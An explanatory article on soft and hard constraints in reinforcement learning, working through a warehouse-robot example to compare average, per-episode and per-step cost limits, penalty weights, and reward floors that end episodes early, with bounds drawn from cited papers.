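# Soft and Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning, and How a Reward Floor Can Make a Soft Constraint Hard

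## What soft and hard constraints are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A constraint limits how it may do this, such as how fast a machine may drive or how much money it may spend. A soft constraint penalises the program for breaking the limit, while a hard constraint makes breaking it impossible. The distinction matters because a program that maximises reward will break a soft constraint whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Designers have several ways to make a limit harder than a penalty alone would make it. One is early termination, in which a violation ends the run and the program receives no more reward. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward and is large enough, only a violation can push the reward below a certain threshold, so the designer can end the run when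 the reward falls below that threshold.

### Reward, return and cost

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. On each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In general, a policy gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

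For example, a warehouse robot might fetch goods in episodes of 100 steps. On each step it receives a task reward between 0 and 1, depending on how much useful carrying it does, so the return of an episode lies between 0 and 100. The robot is supposed to stay out of a marked area of the floor. Each step inside that area has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Cost here is a non-negative number that measures how badly a step breaks the constraint. It is separate from the reward and doesn't reduce it unless the designer picks a penalty weight, which converts cost into lost reward.

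Many formulations also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. They usually discount the costs too. At γ = 0.99, twenty steps in the marked area have a discounted cost of about 18.2 at the start of an episode but about 8.1 at the end, even though anyone standing in the area is in the same danger either way. The robot's episodes are short and equally long, so the example doesn't need discounting (γ = 1), and the total cost of an episode is the number of steps the robot spent inside the area.

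The standard way to put reward and cost into one problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the route the agent took to get there. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem in a form that, for a single cost, comes to this:

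maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] over all policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, d is the cost limit, and E is the average over all the episodes a policy could produce. The solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

### Four readings of one limit

Suppose the warehouse manager asks for "at most one step in the marked area per episode", and the engineer sets d = 1. Over the next 100 episodes, the robot stays out of the area in 95 and spends 20 steps inside it in each of the other 5. That makes 100 violations in 100 episodes, an average of one per episode, so the constraint holds. The manager would probably disagree, because the robot exceeded one step in 5 of the episodes.

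The 95-and-5 pattern is a correct solution to the problem. Suppose the robot has two routes. Going round the area gives a return of 60 and a cost of 0, and cutting through gives a return of 80 and a cost of 20. If the robot cuts through with probability p, its expected return is 60 + 20p and its expected cost is 20p. The limit 20p ≤ 1 means p ≤ 0.05, and since the return rises with p, the best policy is to cut through in one episode out of twenty on average. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in such problems may have to be random, because a mixture of behaviours can meet the cost limit exactly, while a fixed behaviour would exceed it or leave some of it unused.

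The manager's sentence has at least four readings. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formulations that researchers use, and between them these cover all four:

- On average: E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d. Some episodes may go over if others stay under.
- In every episode: P(Σ cₜ ≤ d) = 1. The total cost of an episode never exceeds d, whatever happens in the other episodes.
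- At every step: P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for each t, where ξ is a limit on the cost of a single step. The robot's cost is either 0 or 1, so the only limit that does anything is ξ = 0, which means never inside.
- Any violation: P(cₜ > 0 for some t) ≤ δ. The chance that an episode contains a violation at all is at most δ.

Three robots with the same average show how far apart these are.

| What happens over 100 episodes | Average cost per episode | Cost of the worst episode | Steps inside, out of 10,000 | Episodes with any violation |
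|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 clean, 5 with 20 steps inside | 1 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 step inside in every episode | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 99 clean, 1 spent entirely inside | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

All three robots meet an average limit of 1, and none meets a per-step limit of zero. The robot that dips into the marked area once in every episode is the only one that keeps each episode's total to 1, but it also has the highest possible chance of any violation in an episode. The robot that spent a whole episode in the area has the lowest chance of the three. A designer who picks a reading without thinking about it can rank these robots in the wrong order.

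Clean episodes can cancel out bad ones in an average. In the 95-and-5 pattern, subtracting the allowance of 1 from each episode's total leaves −1 for each clean episode and +19 for each bad one, and 95 × (−1) + 5 × 19 = 0. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) give a starker example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, using a cost function that can go negative. The cost is −1 in odd-numbered episodes and +1 in even-numbered ones, and anything above zero is a violation. After 100 episodes the sum is 0, although half of the episodes broke the constraint. Their "soft" violation sums the costs before checking whether the total is above zero. Their "hard" violation adds up only the positive parts, so good behaviour on one step cannot offset bad behaviour on another.

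The average also runs over starting states, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. If one loading dock in twenty lies behind the marked area, all five bad episodes could begin there. The robot would then drive through the area every time it left that dock, while the average for the whole warehouse stayed within the limit.

Some of the readings imply others. Write N for the number of steps inside the area in one episode. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality (the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances) to show that P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. In the other direction, N is never more than 100 in a 100-step episode, so E[N] ≤ 100 × P(N ≥ 1). By the first inequality, an average limit of 0.05 guarantees at most a 5% chance of any violation. But this limit can also reject robots that meet the 5% target. The 95-and-5 robot has exactly a 5% chance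 of a violation, yet its average is twenty times the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots that must avoid collisions in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the chance of a collision, but the two are not equivalent.

When a violation can happen only once in an episode, N is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of a violation. Kushwaha and colleagues rely on something like this when they treat the expected cost of entering a failure state as the probability of failure. This works for a spacecraft that crashes on landing, but a robot may be able to enter a failure state, leave and enter it again, so the designer would have to set the cost to 1 for the first entry in an episode and 0 afterwards.

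A limit on the total cost of every episode also becomes a limit on every step if the system tracks how much of the limit is left. Wachi and colleagues start with the full limit and subtract each cost as it occurs. The total stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the amount left. With a limit of 3, the robot may spend three steps inside, and after that its limit per step is zero.

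The differences between the readings disappear when the limit is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so they average zero only if the chance of a positive cost is zero in every episode and on every step. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact in *SB-TRPO*. They want a policy that never visits an unsafe state, so they set the limit on expected cost to exactly zero, which lets them use training methods developed for averages. They object to the positive limits common in the field, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They argue that no number of violations is acceptable when any violation is a catastrophe, and that a positive limit is one more setting to tune.

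This seems right as a specification, but an expected cost of zero is easier to specify than to check. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that computing an exact expected cost would require averaging over infinitely many runs, so in practice we can only estimate it from a finite number.

### When softness is what the designer wants

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz et al., 2020) takes its definitions of hard and soft constraints from Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on optimisation. Each constraint consists of a function and a threshold. Every solution must respect the threshold of a hard constraint, but a solution may cross the threshold of a soft one, in which case a rule that the designer fixed beforehand lowers its score.

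In *4.8 Optimization*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, hard constraints determine which solutions are feasible, and soft constraints are costs to minimise. A hard constraint is then the extreme case of a soft one, where the cost of a violation is infinite, or at least larger than all the soft costs could add up to.

The same concern can have a hard part and a soft part. For example, exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia had to fit about 30,000 students and 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots. Every possible timetable gave some student two exams at once, so the scheduling system used a looser hard rule of at most 30 such clashes per section, and a soft constraint to keep the number of clashes low.

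Energy use is the standard example of a soft constraint on a machine. A control system that exceeds its energy target is wasteful but still does its job, and Calian and colleagues add that some desirable behaviour, such as faster or smoother movement, may be possible only if the system occasionally exceeds the target. Wagner and colleagues also treat wear and tear as a soft constraint. Passenger comfort is similar. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss limits on how much a car's acceleration varies, and one sharp turn is unpleasant but not disastrous.

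A soft constraint also helps when nobody knows the right threshold. Calian and colleagues describe a product manager who wants to improve one metric while another drops by no more than "approximately X%", where X is a guess and may not be achievable. If that guess is wrong, a hard limit set there can leave the agent with no acceptable policy.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as colliding in autonomous driving or exceeding voltage limits in power systems. According to the review, methods that enforce hard limits need accurate models of the system and tend to be overcautious. Wachi and colleagues find that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually give up some reward.

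The warehouse robot's constraint could be soft or hard, depending on what the tape on the floor marks. If it marks wet paint, a soft constraint is fine, because the robot should go round the paint but a badly delayed order might justify driving through it. If people work behind the tape, the constraint should be hard. The cost function is the same in both cases, 1 per step inside the taped area, but the designer uses it differently.

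Researchers disagree on the terms and can apply opposite labels to the same formula. Calian and colleagues describe earlier work with a limit on expected cost as using hard constraints. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a limit "a soft statistical statement" and keeps "hard" for tests that each action must pass before the system carries it out. The least confusing definition of a hard constraint is a limit that no acceptable behaviour breaks, provided the writer states when it holds and whether it holds per step, per episode or on average.

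### In training or in use

It matters when a constraint must hold, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. *Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang, 2020) bases the distinction between hard and soft constraints entirely on this. In the hard setting, the agent has a cost budget for the entire learning process, and learning stops if the agent exceeds it. In the soft setting, violations during learning are allowed but count against the agent.

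Wachi and colleagues divide training methods along similar lines. Some methods are meant to produce a policy that stays within the limit once training has finished. Others are meant to stay within it from the first episode, and most of these use per-step limits. Wagner and colleagues say they consider only the finished policy. They assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm.

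That is a sensible assumption for the warehouse robot if a good simulator exists. The robot can drive through a simulated work area ten thousand times, as long as it has stopped doing so by the time it reaches the real floor and the real floor resembles the simulated one. If the robot learns in the warehouse itself, violations during training matter too.

It also faces a limit that no algorithm can remove. An agent that starts without knowing which actions are unsafe can only find out by trying some of them. Wei and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such an agent's total violation grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of steps it takes, so the number of bad steps keeps rising even if their share shrinks towards zero. Methods that guarantee safety throughout learning avoid this limit by assuming some knowledge in advance, such as one action in every state that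 the designer already knows to be safe.

"Safe during training" can also refer only to average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it means that every policy the agent tries has an expected cost of at most d. This guarantee would still allow the 95-and-5 robot to operate from the first day of training.

The Lyapunov and barrier-function review suggests using soft penalties while the system is still learning and strict checks on each action once it is in use. In the simulator, the robot would lose reward for every step inside the marked area. On the real floor, it would have a shield, a component that blocks a step into the area before it happens.

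## Choosing the penalty, and why a price alone leaves the constraint soft

The simplest way to put a limit into training is to penalise the agent for breaking it. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent maximises the penalised reward, rₜ − λcₜ, so each unit of cost lowers the reward by λ.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short cut that spends 3 steps in the marked area and earns 12 extra reward over the rest of the episode. The penalty is 3λ, so the short cut increases the robot's total reward whenever λ is below 4. At λ = 5 the robot avoids this short cut, but it still takes one that spends 3 steps inside and earns 16, because the penalty is 15. Raising λ first removes the violations that earn the least extra reward per step in the area. That is fine if the tape marks wet paint, but if people work behind it, the robot will still drive among them when the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

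### Rare violations

Many violations are accidents that result from risks the agent takes. Suppose the robot can cut a corner close to the tape, which earns 0.5 extra reward but has a 1% chance of making the wheels slip and putting the robot inside the area for one step. The expected penalty is 0.01λ, so the robot gains on average by cutting the corner whenever λ is below 50. In general, an action that gains g and has a probability p of a violation with cost 1 is worthwhile on average whenever λ < g/p. If the chance of slipping is one in a thousand, λ has to reach 500 to deter the robot, and if it is one in a million, λ has to reach 500,000.

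For any finite λ, then, an action that gains g still raises the expected return if its chance of a violation is below g/λ. At λ = 10,000, the robot will accept a risk of just under 1 in 20,000 for a gain of 0.5. If it does so on all 100 steps, it enters the area in about one episode out of 200.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for governing AI agents that use software tools, builds a counterexample from this. The agent has two actions. The safe one earns 0. The risky one earns G with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation, with a penalty of M, with probability ε. The expected return of the risky action is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). For any finite M, a small enough ε meets this condition, so an agent that maximises reward takes the risky action. (With G = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the expected return reaches zero at M = 49.5 instead of 50, because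 here the agent doesn't collect G when a violation happens.) A separate cost with a limit of zero forbids the risky action whatever G is.

The algebra is right, but it fixes M first and chooses ε afterwards. In any given environment, ε already has a value, and any M above G(1 − ε)/ε makes the agent choose the safe action. So the example shows that no single penalty works in every environment, but each environment may still have a penalty that works there. Besanson acknowledges this and claims only that cases of failure exist. The example also includes an action with no risk. On a real floor, every route might carry a tiny chance of a skid, so a limit of exactly zero could rule out every useful policy.

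The agent is right to take the risk if a violation really does as much harm as losing M reward, and wrong only if the designer meant M as "never". Besanson has the second case in mind, in regulated businesses where violations are rare, the gain is immediate, and nobody can convert the legal consequences into units of reward. The designer is also unlikely to know ε in these businesses. A designer who believes it is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000 will set the penalty about a hundred times too low.

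### When a finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty works if gains have an upper bound and the chance of a violation has a lower bound. Suppose no policy beats the best compliant policy by more than G in expected return, and every deterministic policy that can violate the constraint has an expected cost of at least k. Then any λ above G/k makes all of those violating policies worse than the best compliant one. Randomising doesn't change this, because a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to violate halves both its gain and its expected cost.

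The robot's return lies between 0 and 100, so G is at most 100. In a simulator with no randomness, an episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so any λ above 100 is enough. If the wheels can slip and the smallest expected cost is 0.01, λ has to be above 10,000. These figures are safe for a designer who knows little else, but a smaller λ can be enough. In the earlier example with two routes, cutting through the area earned 20 extra reward at a cost of 20, so any λ above 1 is enough.

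If the numbers of states, actions and steps are all finite, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so k is above zero and some finite λ is sufficient. This assumes that a compliant policy exists. Without one, the agent violates the constraint whatever the value of λ. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which is about training language models to reason under a worst-case cost limit, makes the same assumption for an infinite penalty. The best policy then almost surely avoids violations if some compliant policy has a finite return. To ensure that compliant behaviour exists, the paper suggests setting the limit at a high quantile of the costs of correct answers from a model trained by imitation.

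A designer who can tolerate a small chance of a violation needs less. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), the agent can see how much cost it has built up, and it pays λ times the total cost of an episode if that total exceeds a limit c_max. An infinite λ gives a policy that keeps every episode within the limit. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit to at most α, it is enough that

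λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄) / (α · c_max)

where Ψ* is the best expected return with no constraint and Ψ̄ is the best with every episode within the limit. The reasoning is short. The agent could always comply and receive Ψ̄, so it never pays more than Ψ* − Ψ̄ in expected penalties. Each episode over the limit costs it at least λ · c_max, which caps how often such episodes can happen.

For the robot with two routes, Ψ* is 80 and Ψ̄ is 60. With a limit of one step per episode and α = 0.05, the formula gives λ ≥ 400. At α = 0.01 the minimum rises to 2,000, and it grows without bound as α goes to zero. The formula is very conservative here because it covers violations of just over one step, while cutting through the area takes 20. A λ above 1 is already enough to stop the robot from taking that route.

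### Limits above zero

A price works poorly when the limit allows some violations, rather than none or very few. For example, the same two-route robot, limited to an average cost of 1, should cut through in 5% of episodes. If it cuts through with probability p, its expected penalised return is 60 + 20p − 20λp. If λ is below 1, the best policy is to always cut through, and if λ is above 1, it is to never cut through. At exactly λ = 1, every p gives 60, so cutting through in 5% of episodes is no better than always or never doing so.

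*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example and concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where the designer allows some risk. The agent in the example is allowed to fail with a discounted probability of at most 0.01. The correct policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10, and at that penalty the policy that always fails is also optimal.

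The designer can instead penalise the policy's average cost for exceeding the limit, rather than penalising each unit of cost. If u is the average cost, the robot's expected return before the penalty is 60 + u. If the designer subtracts ρ times the amount by which u exceeds 1, then for any ρ above 1 the best policy has u = 1 exactly. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty because a finite weight gives the solution of the original constrained problem. If the designer subtracts ρ times the square of the excess, the best u is 1 + 1/(2ρ), which is above the limit for every finite ρ. It is 1.5 at ρ = 1 and 1.05 at ρ = 10. The squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small enough excess always adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts.

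This matches the general rule in *CSPO* (2026) that smooth penalties such as squares usually need an infinite weight to be exact, and that only certain penalties with a kink at the limit are exact at a finite weight, under further conditions. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) still uses the square in its main method, but recommends the kinked version for analysing problems that are not smooth. Both versions require estimates of the average cost and of how it changes with the policy, and the mismatch between the two estimates can bias training.

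When the limit is zero, the excess equals the average cost, because costs can't be negative. The ordinary penalty λc is then already a kinked penalty, which is why a finite λ could be enough in the previous examples. For a positive limit, the weight must exceed the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. For this robot, that rate is 1. The rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which Lagrangian methods try to learn during training.

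### Working out how large the penalty must be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the mildest penalty that always produces a safe policy. They consider undiscounted tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal, and in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. They replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with what they call the Minmax penalty:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}

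R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely. The minimum must exclude pairs of equally safe policies, or C would be zero whenever there were two safe routes. C is 1 when the result of every action is certain and approaches 0 as results depend more on chance.

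For rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter of 100 steps, the formula gives −100 when C = 1 and −10,000 when C = 0.01. The size of the penalty is again the largest possible gain divided by a probability. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value at the unsafe states makes the best policy safe, whatever the task rewards are. A policy is "safe" here if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, which could still be high on a slippery floor.

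They also state the converse, that any milder penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, but this can't be true for every task. For example, a robot might be one step from a goal worth 1 and one step from an unsafe state, with rewards between 0 and 1 and D = C = 1. The formula gives a penalty of −1, but the robot already prefers the goal if the reward for the unsafe state is −0.5. The Minmax penalty is better understood as a sufficient penalty that doesn't depend on the details of the task.

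Computing D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so their algorithm uses the agent's value estimates, which are its running predictions of future return. The penalty is the lowest estimate so far minus the highest. In a version of a Safety Gym navigation task where any collision ended the episode, agents trained this way collided far less often than agents trained with three standard methods, over 10 runs each, but earned lower returns.

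Discounting makes the required penalty larger, sometimes much larger. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in systems with no randomness, a finite penalty is sufficient if there is a maximum time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. Suppose the robot reaches a point where it can no longer brake in time, and enters the area T steps later. At that point, the penalty is discounted by a factor of γᵀ, so the designer has to multiply it by roughly 1/γᵀ to compensate. With T = 20, that multiplier is about 1.2 at γ = 0.99 and about 8.2 at γ = 0.9.

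The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In their simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6, a reward of 1 for being near the target position required a failure penalty of 111, because the satellite also earned the reward when passing through too fast to avoid failure. A reward function that instead penalized speed and thrust required 136. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. One practical lesson is to apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, such as when the robot can no longer stop before the tape, without waiting for it to cross.

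Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive bounds that a designer can calculate. Their agents receive a reward α for completing the task, a penalty λ for a violation, which ends the episode, and a further penalty for the effort they use. Without discounting, λ must exceed α, and the total effort penalty on a compliant run must stay below α. Every run that completes the task within the constraints then has a positive return, and every run that ends in a violation has a negative one. With discounting, λ must exceed α/γⁿ, where n is the step limit minus the shortest time in which the agents could finish if they ignored the constraint. The extra factor is needed because a late penalty is discounted more than an early reward.

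Both results hold only for systems without noise, so they don't cover the wheels that slip one time in a hundred. Calculating the bounds also requires quantities such as the shortest completion time, and the proposed way to find these is to solve two simpler versions of the task first.

### What a very large penalty does to training

Once the penalty λ exceeds the sufficient value, the optimal policy never incurs it, so raising λ further leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, as Massiani and colleagues prove. But a larger penalty makes that behaviour harder for the agent to find by trial and error.

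Ni and colleagues tested their bound on λ with three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. With α = 10, the bound gave a λ of about 12.5. At 1.25 the agents collided more often, as the theory predicts. At 125 they kept clear of each other but took longer and failed to cover the landmarks more often. In a second task, where the aim was to make as few moves as possible, a penalty ten times too large made the agents move more. In theory the best policy is the same at 12.5 and 125, so these losses must come from the learning. The experiments used three random seeds.

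Value estimates are one likely reason. Suppose the robot moves its estimate for a state a tenth of the way towards each new result. With λ = 10,000, one slip lowers the estimate by about 1,000, although a whole episode earns at most 100. Each later visit without a slip shrinks that error by a tenth, so it takes 66 such visits to bring the error below 1. But the robot avoids the state because its estimate is so low, so it doesn't make those visits. If a neural network produces the estimates, one bad result also lowers the estimates for similar states, including safe ones.

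A larger λ also makes the penalty noisier. In the corner example, a λ of 50 makes the average penalty equal to the gain of 0.5, but the penalty on a single try is either 0 or 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. For a one-in-a-million slip, the break-even λ is 500,000 and the standard deviation is 500, while the gain is still 0.5. *CSPO* warns that large weights increase the variance of the training gradients and make policies overcautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to −5 in a small grid world with lava, where random actions overrode a quarter of the agent's actions. Mild penalties produced unsafe policies, and severe ones made learning take longer.

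The agent also learns nothing from a penalty until it incurs one. If the robot cuts the corner 10,000 times and the chance of slipping is one in a million each time, there is a 99% chance that it never slips. In that case it learns that cutting the corner is worth 0.5, however large λ is.

### A price in place of a budget

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty with an enforced limit. They trained a controller to give fast-acting and long-acting insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A simulated day had 288 steps, and the controller had a budget of 40 interventions. In the standard version, the controller could see its remaining budget, and the environment blocked any intervention that would exceed it. For the comparison, they removed the block, hid the remaining budget, and subtracted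 0.1 times the resource cost from the reward.

| | Enforced budget of 40 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 91.04% | 96.67% |
| Time with blood sugar too low | 0% | 0% |

The penalised controller used about twice as many activations and controlled blood sugar better. This is how an agent should respond to a low penalty, because the extra insulin improved its reward by more than the 0.1 deducted for each activation. An activation is one use of one type of insulin. Elsewhere in the paper, a controller that gives both types at once records about 44 activations without breaking the budget, so 82.6 may overstate the excess. But the penalised controller used long-acting insulin on an average of 52.8 steps a day, which alone is over the budget of 40.

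Mguni and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty gives no guarantee on resources at any λ they could realistically tune. The theory above supports the lack of a guarantee, but the experiment tests only one λ, with one training seed, five evaluation episodes and one virtual patient. It shows that a λ of 0.1 was too low. The experiment also removed the block and the controller's view of its remaining budget at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The penalised reward doesn't include the limit of 40, so it subtracts the same amount for the first intervention of the day as for the eighty-third.

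A higher λ would probably bring the total down, and a search over several values might find one at which the controller averages 40. But that value would depend on how much each dose is worth, so a different patient or a larger dinner could push the total over the budget again.

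## Stopping the episode at a reward floor, and the bound this gives

A penalty only changes which actions the agent prefers, so if it is too small, the agent can keep violating the constraint for the whole episode. Ending the episode early limits violations more directly, because the agent can't violate the constraint again after its last step. With a reward floor, the environment ends the episode as soon as the reward falls below a set value. This puts an upper bound on the violations in an episode, even if the agent doesn't care whether the episode ends.

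The size of the bound depends on which quantity the designer compares with the floor: the penalised reward of each step, the running sum of penalised rewards since the start of the episode, or the running sum of the penalties alone.

### A floor on each step

Suppose the environment ends the episode when rₜ − λcₜ < f. Any step that doesn't trigger the stop has rₜ − λcₜ ≥ f, and therefore

cₜ ≤ (rₜ − f)/λ ≤ (r_max − f)/λ

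where r_max is the highest task reward on a step. For the warehouse robot with λ = 5 and f = 0, the right-hand side is 0.2. The robot's cost is either 0 or 1, so every step inside the marked area ends the episode, and no episode can contain more than one.

The floor should also leave compliant steps alone. Let r_min be the minimum reward, which is the smallest task reward on a compliant step, and let c_min be the smallest cost of a violation. Compliant steps score at least r_min, and violating steps score at most r_max − λc_min. A floor is certain to stop every violation and no compliant step if

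r_max − λc_min < f ≤ r_min

Such a floor exists only if λc_min > r_max − r_min. With λ = 5, the robot's compliant steps score between 0 and 1 and its violating steps between −5 and −4, so any floor above −4 and up to 0 works. With λ = 0.5, violating steps score between −0.5 and 0.5, which overlaps the compliant range. A floor of 0 misses violations on steps where the robot earns 0.5 or more. A floor just above 0.5 catches every violation, but it also ends the episode when the robot is only waiting for a door to open.

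With a floor, any λ above 1 is enough for the robot, whatever the probability of a slip, because the penalty only has to make a violation recognisable in the reward. The penalty had to be much larger without a floor, because it had to deter the robot from cutting a corner where it rarely slips. The robot may still cut the corner when there is a floor, and the episode stops only after it slips.

"Lower bound on the reward" could mean the floor f, the minimum reward r_min, or a clipping value, which some training software substitutes for any reward below it. With λ = 5, for example, the floor could be −2 while the minimum reward is 0. If the software clips rewards at −1 and then compares them with a floor of −2, the stop never happens, so the environment should compare the reward with the floor before any clipping.

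No λ perfectly separates steps that violate the constraint from steps that don't if violations can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the cost is the robot's distance past the tape in metres. With λ = 5 and f = 0, a robot earning the full reward of 1 can drive 20 cm past the tape on every step without triggering the stop. At λ = 100 it can still drive 1 cm past. A robot that earns nothing triggers the stop at any distance past the tape, so the robot can go further past without being stopped when its task reward is higher.

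If the environment can read the cost directly, ending the episode whenever the cost is above the limit is simpler and needs no λ. A reward floor makes sense mainly when the component that ends the episode receives only the reward.

### A floor on the running sum

A designer who can tolerate a few violations might end the episode when the sum of all penalised rewards so far falls below F. Write R for the total task reward so far and C for the total cost. While the episode continues, R − λC ≥ F, so

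C ≤ (R − F)/λ

The step that triggers the stop adds its own cost before the environment can end the episode. This bound is calculated just before that step, so the final total cost can exceed it by up to c_max, the largest cost of a single step.

With λ = 5 and F = −20, a robot that earns the full reward on all 100 steps can commit 24 violations and finish with 100 − 120 = −20, which isn't below the floor. The designer might expect the floor to allow only four violations, because 4 × 5 = 20, but that calculation leaves out the reward the robot earns. Raising F to 0 still allows 20 violations. The robot could work without a violation for 80 steps, building up a sum of 80, then spend the last 20 steps inside the area at a net loss of 4 each. In an episode of 1,000 steps with the same floor, it could spend 200 steps inside.

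The order of the steps also matters. With F = −20, a robot that enters the area at the start and stays there reaches −24 on its sixth step, which ends the episode. After a productive hour, the same six steps would not end it. This might be acceptable if the tape marks off wet paint, but if people work behind it, the robot's earlier deliveries do not make them any safer.

Raising λ above 100 while keeping F = 0 helps, because the robot can't earn more than 100 in an episode, so its first violation always makes the sum negative. A λ above 100 was also enough to deter the robot in a simulator without randomness. Raising F above 0 doesn't help, because it would stop a compliant robot that earns nothing on its first step.

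*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies this kind of floor in a simpler setting. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, and there are no states to track. The paper's main example is a drug trial in which each patient's outcome scores between −1 and 1, and the trial ends when the total falls to −B, a threshold that an ethics committee might set.

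Past successes raise the total here too. If each cure scores 1 and each failure −1, a trial that starts with 100 cures can continue through almost 100 + B failures in a row. The floor can also end a trial of a good drug through bad luck. With B = 5, a drug that cures 70% of patients eventually hits the floor with probability (0.3/0.7)⁵, or about 1.4%.

An early stop also loses the reward from all the remaining rounds. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, although some policies can in ordinary bandit problems. They conclude that a successful agent has to start with options that already look good, and explore the others once it has built up a margin.

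### A floor on the penalties alone

Leaving task reward out of the running sum prevents the agent from offsetting violations with good work. The environment then ends the episode when −λC < F, so while the episode continues,

C ≤ −F/λ

With λ = 5, a floor of −20 stops the episode at the fifth violation, and a floor of 0 stops it at the first. The robot's earnings and the length of the episode make no difference. The floor is in effect a cost budget expressed in units of reward, so only the ratio of F to λ matters. A floor of −40 with λ = 10 gives the same limit as a floor of −20 with λ = 5.

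| What the environment compares with the floor | Floor (λ = 5) | Most steps inside the area in a 100-step episode |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward of each step | 0 | 1 |
| Running sum of penalised rewards | −20 | 24 |
| Running sum of penalised rewards | 0 | 20 |
| Running sum of penalties | −20 | 5 |
| Running sum of penalties | 0 | 1 |

These counts include any step that triggers the stop. To keep the total cost within a budget B, the environment should end the episode once the total exceeds B − c_max, where c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step. This leaves room for one more step. If the robot may spend at most four steps inside, the floor should be −15, which ends the episode on the fourth. Subtracting c_max matters more when costs vary. If the cost is the number of people within a metre of the robot, and as many as six can be that close, an episode with a budget of 4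 could reach a total of 10 without the subtraction.

With a budget of zero, B − c_max is negative, so the episode would have to end before its first step. Stopping the episode after a violation can't prevent the first violation, but a shield can.

The bound also assumes that the agent stops. In *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, a termination removes future reward from the learning calculation but doesn't reset the environment. The simulated robot keeps moving and can keep violating the constraint, so the bound on total cost doesn't apply. Stopping can also be a problem if the robot halts among the people it was supposed to avoid. The bound is per episode, so 1,000 training episodes with a limit of one violation each can contain 1,000 violations.

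### Why the agent needs to see the running total

Whether the episode ends depends only on the current step if the floor applies to each step separately, but it also depends on earlier steps if the floor applies to a running sum. For example, the robot might be at the entrance to a short cut that spends 3 steps inside the area, with a budget of 4. If it has used none of the budget, it can take the short cut, but if it has already used 2, the episode ends on the third step of the short cut. A robot that observes only its position can't tell these two situations apart.

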